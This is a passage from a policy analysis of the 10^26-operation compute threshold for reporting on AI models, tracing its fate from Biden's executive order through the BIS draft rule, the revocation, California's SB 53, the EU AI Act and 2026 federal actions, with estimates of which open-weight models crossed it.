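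Training compute for the largest models has grown four- or fivefold a year, so a threshold that covers almost no developers one year may cover many a few years later. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) puts the number of public models above 10^26 operations at two in April 2025 and forecasts between 45 and 148 by the end of 2028, with a median of 81. These figures include models from all countries, so far fewer US companies would have had to report.

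The cost of crossing the threshold also falls. One of the growth estimates behind the forecast is that chips become 1.65 times as efficient each year. If the price of a chip-hour stayed the same, the $140 million run would cost about $19 million after four years. A company that BIS defines as small could then afford it, which would make the small-company objection much stronger than it was in 2023.

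Section 4.2(b) of the order told Commerce to update the technical conditions regularly. BIS acknowledged in its draft that more companies would cross the threshold, but wrote that updates "may limit" the increase. Mozilla wanted a firmer commitment to review the conditions at least every six months, so that BIS would stay focused on the most advanced models. The request was modest, and the record supports it, since the proposed rule left the model threshold at 10^26 and BIS gave no date for revisiting it.

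Which way the threshold should move is less obvious. Mozilla worried that an unchanged threshold would cover too many developers, which suggests raising it. Encode Justice, a youth organization that supported the rule, also wanted revisions twice a year, but partly for the opposite reason. It warned in its *Comment on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* that within five years a model might match the best models of 2024 with a fraction of the compute, which suggests lowering the threshold.

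If the purpose is to watch the leading developers, the threshold can rise as the largest training runs grow. Kumar and Manning found that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run would catch a steady median of 14 to 16 models a year. But under this rule, a model could stop being reportable because someone else had trained a bigger one. If the purpose is to catch every model that could help someone make a weapon, the threshold has to fall as training methods improve, and the rule will cover more and smaller developers. Regular reviews would have forced BIS to make the difficult choice between these purposes.

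### Reporting as a first step

Many open-source advocates feared that the reporting requirements might lead to restrictions. Axios described a concern that the order was a first step toward curbing open models, and quoted Horowitz calling parts of it "stunningly obviously regulatory capture", meaning that large companies had shaped the rules to suit themselves. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had added to the suspicion by publicly backing licensing. Narayanan and colleagues thought the registry could lead to licensing or liability, but they also saw uses for it compatible with openness.

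In March 2024, 23 organizations and 24 academics sent Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo a letter titled *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society* (2024). The signatories included Mozilla, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Open Source Initiative and Narayanan. They asked the government to judge open models by the risk they add, and to develop measures of risk that do not rely solely on compute. They did not object to reporting and accepted that openness can sometimes make risks worse.

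The signatories mainly opposed export controls, which can require a company to get government permission before sending a technology abroad. Such controls could in practice prevent the publication of weights, because anyone abroad can download what is on a public website. The signatories argued that broad controls would damage research and competition, might not work, and might violate the constitutional protection of speech. They cited court decisions from the 1990s and 2000 that treated encryption source code as protected expression. It is uncertain whether courts would extend this protection to model weights, which nobody can read as they read code. The argument is much weaker against a confidential report that leaves the developer free to publish.

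Open-source advocates had reason to fear export controls. BIS, the Commerce Department agency that would receive the reports, also administers those controls. The signatories quoted the official in charge of BIS, Alan Estevez, who had said in December 2023 that his staff were discussing large language models. Mozilla raised export controls again in its comment on the proposed rule, while acknowledging that the rule did not directly discuss them.

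One answer to the objection that reporting was a step toward a ban is that NTIA advised against restricting weights in July 2024, but NTIA left the option open for the future. Its report mentioned licensing before release as one possibility and export-control law as a possible legal basis. Developers' reports to BIS could have provided the evidence for such a restriction, but they could also have shown that a feared capability had not appeared, so reporting was not a step toward a ban.

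Later events support both sides a little. In January 2025, the Biden administration used 10^26 operations again to define the models covered by its AI Diffusion Framework, a set of export controls. The number had thus moved from a reporting rule into a restriction, although the framework exempted published weights. In July 2026, however, a year and a half after Trump revoked the order, Fortune reported that Washington was debating whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models, and industry defended open weights in Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Competition with China and the accusation against Moonshot had revived the idea of restrictions without the help of any reports to BIS.

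Some criticism of the order was about bans from the beginning. The *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023), prepared for a Senate forum that December, argued that prohibiting open-source AI would harm security, competition and academic research, and that licensing would favor large companies. Neither argument bears directly on a duty to report. Casado also compared open source to peer review, since many people look for flaws, and said the industry had solved the problem of explaining how models reach their conclusions. The November letter to Biden contained a similar claim. The claim was false, as Casado later admitted, and the error weakens his comparison because outsiders cannot check a list of weights the way they check source code.

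### Supporters who wanted more reporting

Several groups told BIS that the proposed rule required too little. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, called the proposal valuable and "thoughtfully limited in scope" in its *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024). But it noted that the order and the draft's preamble both listed four subjects of testing, from biological weapons to self-replication, while the operative text required only "relevant" red-team results. METR wanted the four subjects added to the operative text, including any tests that a company had already run. It also asked BIS to encrypt the emails in which companies would describe their plans, a sensible request since a central file on the largest training runs would be a target for spies.

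Palisade Research, a non-profit, wanted BIS to hear from people other than a company's official representatives. It proposed a protected or anonymous channel for employees and quarterly interviews with staff from different teams. It also proposed requiring companies to forecast when dangerous abilities might appear and to report within five days any major improvement with imminent implications for national defense. MIRI's *Response to BIS AI Reporting Requirements RFC* (2024) similarly asked for extra reports on significant unexpected developments. Chaudhry (2024), in *BIS rule for establishment of reporting requirements*, also called for a channel for workers, as well as a chip registry to track large concentrations of computing hardware.

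These requests partly support the critics who expected the reporting to grow. Quarterly interviews would have been more work for a developer than a short email and a questionnaire. But none of these measures would have let BIS delay a release, and most would have treated open and closed developers alike.

Encode proposed letting BIS request information outside the quarterly schedule, including in the two weeks before a new model's public release. This would have mattered most to open-weight developers. Encode cited a report that one leading developer had given its safety team only nine days to test a model before release, and calculated that under the proposed schedule BIS might not have learned of such an incident for two and a half months. The developer of a closed model could still withdraw access or add safeguards at that point, but for an open-weight model, a request in the two weeks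 before release would have been BIS's last chance to ask about the tests while the developer could still change its plans.

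## The revocation of January 2025 and what became of the threshold

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. The revocation ended the order's instruction to the Commerce Department to collect reports on large models and clusters. It did not repeal the statute that authorized the reporting, and by then other rules had adopted the threshold of 10^26 operations. California's rule now requires more of a developer when releasing a model than Biden's order did.

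### What Trump revoked, and why

Trump revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda with Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The AI order was item (ggg), between an order on COVID-19 vaccination for federal workers and one on sanctions in the West Bank. In the opening section, Trump attacks diversity programs, border policy and climate policy, but gives no reason for revoking the AI order.

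Trump gave his reasons three days later in Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He described existing AI policies as barriers to innovation and called for AI systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The administration also complained that Biden had imposed "unnecessarily burdensome requirements for companies developing and deploying AI", Fortune (2025) reported. Trump used stronger language in December 2025, when he called Executive Order 14110 an attempt to "paralyze this industry" in *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

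These objections were to a very long order as a whole, and they applied poorly to its reporting duty because it covered few companies and placed little burden on them. Neither January order mentions the 10^26 threshold or open weights.

The law firm Mintz (2025) noted that the repeal left existing and pending requirements in doubt until the second order, three days later, settled how to deal with them. In that order, Trump told three White House advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with the new policy, as far as the law allowed, and grant whatever exemptions they could in the meantime.

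This review did not weaken NTIA's advice against restricting open weights. The AI Action Plan that Trump commissioned in the same order, published in July 2025, encouraged open-weight models and let developers decide whether to publish their weights.

### The unfinished rule

BIS never finalized the reporting rule it proposed in September 2024, so no company ever had to file a quarterly notice. BIS does not seem to have formally withdrawn the proposal either. Eight months after the revocation, Commerce still listed the rule at the "Final Rule Stage", according to the list reproduced in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025).

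The listing probably reflects inertia more than any plan to issue the rule. In its *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* for the 2026 fiscal year, the Department of Commerce named three important BIS actions, on AI export controls, copper tariffs and drones, but did not mention the reporting rule. A later summary of the department's agenda by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg lists several withdrawn BIS rules without this one, but it covers only rules affecting international trade, so the reporting rule may still have been withdrawn.

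Withdrawing the proposed rule would have changed little, because a proposed rule is not binding. More importantly, the government kept the power to demand the same information. The reporting was based on Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which a President cannot revoke because it is a statute. Commerce also did not need Biden's AI order to use that power, since President Obama had delegated it to the department in Executive Order 13603 in 2012. As long as Congress keeps renewing the Act, BIS could send AI developers another survey without a new executive order.

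The Institute for Law & AI had predicted that the reporting requirements were "here to stay" unless the next administration chose to scrap them. It was right about both their legal standing and their dependence on the administration, since a new President could stop requiring the reports without a court ruling.

### Export controls on closed weights

A week before leaving office, the Biden administration used the same threshold for export controls. The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published as *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, required licenses to export advanced chips and the weights of certain closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A company might have needed a license to copy such weights to a datacenter abroad.

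The rule did not cover published weights, so a developer could have needed a license to send a model privately to one foreign customer but not to post it for everyone. This makes sense as a judgment that open models bring benefits that private transfers do not, and that the leading closed models were the ones worth guarding. It looks odd as security policy, because publishing the weights also gives them to that customer.

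Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of this rule, but on 13 May Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. The rule remained legally in effect, as the Government Accountability Office confirmed a year later in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). BIS removed most of the rule, including the export classification for model weights, on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

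BIS replaced it with a trigger based on hardware. Exporters now need a license to supply advanced chips to a datacenter anywhere if they know that it will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each value. For Nvidia's H100, this gives

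989 trillion operations per second × 16 bits ≈ 15,800 units,

so about 760 chips reach the limit. The 8-bit figure comes out the same, because the speed doubles while the number of bits halves. BIS had thus avoided the ambiguity about numerical precision in the old cluster threshold.

*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the agency's announcement, presents the rule as a way to stop Chinese companies from renting abroad the technology they cannot import. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.) The rule may make it harder for Chinese developers to train large open-weight models, but it does not restrict publishing or downloading them.

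### California and the European Union

The most important American law that still uses the 10^26 threshold is California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. A year earlier, Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill with the same threshold, arguing that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. SB 53 uses the threshold mainly to trigger disclosure requirements.

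The law has no exemption for open weights. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new model above the threshold, and deployment includes letting others modify or copy the model. The report includes the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and publish a framework for managing it. The framework has to explain how they protect unreleased weights, so open-weight developers don't have to explain how they protect weights that anyone can download.

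Biden's order required nothing on release day, but California requires the developer to publish a report by then. The developer can post the report and the weights together, and it does not need the state's approval.

SB 53 also settles most of the fine-tuning problem that the federal texts left open. A developer must add its later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the original training, so it cannot stay below the threshold by splitting the work into stages. The law does not cover a business that downloads a very large model and does a small amount of fine-tuning, because it applies only to a developer that has used, or intends to use, enough computing power itself.

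The threshold survived in state law, but in the December 2025 order Trump also directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws.

The European Union set its threshold ten times lower. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", although its developer can contest this. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft and attack. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025.

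The Act exempts free and open-source models from some paperwork, mainly technical documentation for regulators and for businesses that build on the model. Their developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A model with systemic risk loses the exemption. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, trained with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, was well below the American threshold but nearly four times the European one.

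For an open-weight developer, the duty to reduce risks is much more demanding than reporting, because the developer has to do most of that work before releasing the weights. The AI Act also applies to models offered in the EU wherever the developer is based, whereas the BIS draft would have automatically exempted a Chinese company.

Even the lower threshold of 10^25 operations excludes some capable models, such as DeepSeek V3, which used about a third of that. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as systemic, but only if it knows about the model.

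### From compute to tests and voluntary access

In June 2026 Trump returned to the problem of advance warning with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order contains no compute figure. Trump instead told agencies to develop a classified test of what AI models can do in cyberattack and defense. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

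This is closer to what critics of compute thresholds had wanted. But developers could calculate before training whether a model would reach the old threshold. To find out whether a model meets the classified one, they have to ask the government, which needs at least a partly trained model to test. The test also covers only cyber capabilities, whereas the red-team results under Biden's order were to include biological weapons and self-replication.

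The new order imposes no obligations on a developer that plans to publish weights. The developer may ask whether its model qualifies and, if it does, may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". Trump specified that nothing in this part of the order authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance for publishing or distributing models.

The voluntary process fits closed models better than open ones. It is built around companies that first share a model with selected partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, and widen access later. An open-weight developer could do the same and post the weights last, but one that goes straight to a public download has no partner stage from which to count the 30 days. If an open-weight developer did take part, officials could test the model while the developer could still hold it back,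 whereas under Biden's order they would have received only the developer's account of its own tests.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out a weakness of voluntary cooperation, that major developers can decline to participate. It also noted that the administration had gone well beyond voluntary cooperation when it required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Commerce lifted its export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 around 1 July (Kelley and DiMolfetta, *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*, 2026).

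Such an order can work on Anthropic because the company runs the models on servers it controls and can switch off access. It would do little about weights that thousands of people had already downloaded. Export rules also generally do not cover technology that is already public, so to stop an open-weight model this way, officials would have to know about its release in advance and act before it happened. They could have learned of the coming release from the compute reports.

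The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with Trump on 29 September 2026, is voluntary too. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. All except Anthropic have published the weights of at least one language model, counting models from xAI, which SpaceX acquired. These steps apply whether or not a company publishes its weights, and regardless of how much compute it uses. An auditor might well advise a company against a planned release, but that advice would not have the force of a government veto.

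### The industry's defense of open weights

By July 2026 some administration officials wanted to limit the use of open models, and many of the most popular ones were Chinese. Nvidia published an open letter against a ban, with support from Microsoft, IBM, Meta, more than a dozen other technology firms and non-profit groups including the Linux Foundation. According to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, other tech giants caution against open-source AI ban in open letter* (2026), the Commerce Department had considered blocking access to Chinese companies' models the year before.

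The economic case in the letter is strong. A business that can download a model can adapt it and run it on its own machines instead of buying access from a closed provider. The signatories argued that this creates competition among cloud and chip companies as well as model developers. Several of them have an interest in the outcome because they sell chips and cloud services, but this does not make the argument wrong.

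The signatories' answer on security is weaker. They conceded that it is hard to track how people use open models, which can complicate efforts to stop cybercrime, but replied that a broad community of researchers can find and fix a model's vulnerabilities. Those fixes help a business whose AI system might be attacked, but they don't help much against a criminal who uses a sound model to attack someone else and has no reason to install them.

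Moonshot was accused of using distillation to develop Kimi K3. The signatories asked for targeted legal and commercial remedies instead of broad restrictions on the technique. Neither this dispute nor the proposed ban had much to do with the old reporting duty. Officials would have learned nothing from American developers' compute reports about how a Chinese company trained its model, and a ban on using Chinese weights would apply regardless of how much compute was used to train them.

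### Which models have crossed 10^26

The clearest early case is Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 3 took several times 10^26 operations. xAI released the model in February 2025, after the revocation, but Musk had announced in early January that the main training was complete. If that estimate is right, the run crossed the threshold while Biden's order was still in force, and xAI should have been reporting on it since the planning stage. Any such report would be confidential.

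xAI trained Grok 3 at its Colossus cluster in Memphis, which began with 100,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation. Counted as H100s in dense 16-bit arithmetic, they had a theoretical maximum of 9.89 × 10^19 operations per second, about 1% below the cluster threshold. In 8-bit arithmetic they were at nearly twice the threshold. The ambiguity in the order could thus have decided whether one of the world's largest AI clusters was reportable, at least until xAI expanded it.

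Musk said in August 2025 that xAI would publish Grok 3's weights in about six months, which made Grok 3 an obvious candidate to become the first open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

Grok 3 was one of the few models above the threshold at first; Kumar and Manning counted two for April 2025. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, released that July, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. The number of models above the threshold has very probably grown since then, but leading American developers seldom publish their training compute, so outsiders have to infer it from chips, training time and spending.

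Open-weight developers often publish enough to make the calculation easy, and many of their best-known models are nowhere near the threshold. These three are mixture-of-experts models, for which only the active parameters count:

| Open-weight model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta, April 2025) | 17 billion | 22 trillion | 2.2 × 10^24 | 2% |
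| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba, April 2025) | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10^24 | 5% |
| GLM-5 (Z.ai, February 2026) | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10^24 | 7% |

All three used less than a fifth of the compute that Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. OpenAI reported that gpt-oss-120b, an American open-weight model from August 2025, took 2.1 million H100-hours to train, about 3% of the 70 million that 10^26 operations would take at 40% utilization.

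It is harder to tell whether the largest open-weight models of 2026 crossed the 10^26-operation threshold, though Kimi K3 in particular may have. Training compute depends on active rather than total parameters, so a total of a trillion or more does not show that a model crossed it. A model trained on 50 trillion tokens would need about 330 billion active parameters to reach 10^26 operations, more than eight times as many as GLM-5 has. A smaller model could also reach the threshold with a great deal of reinforcement learning.
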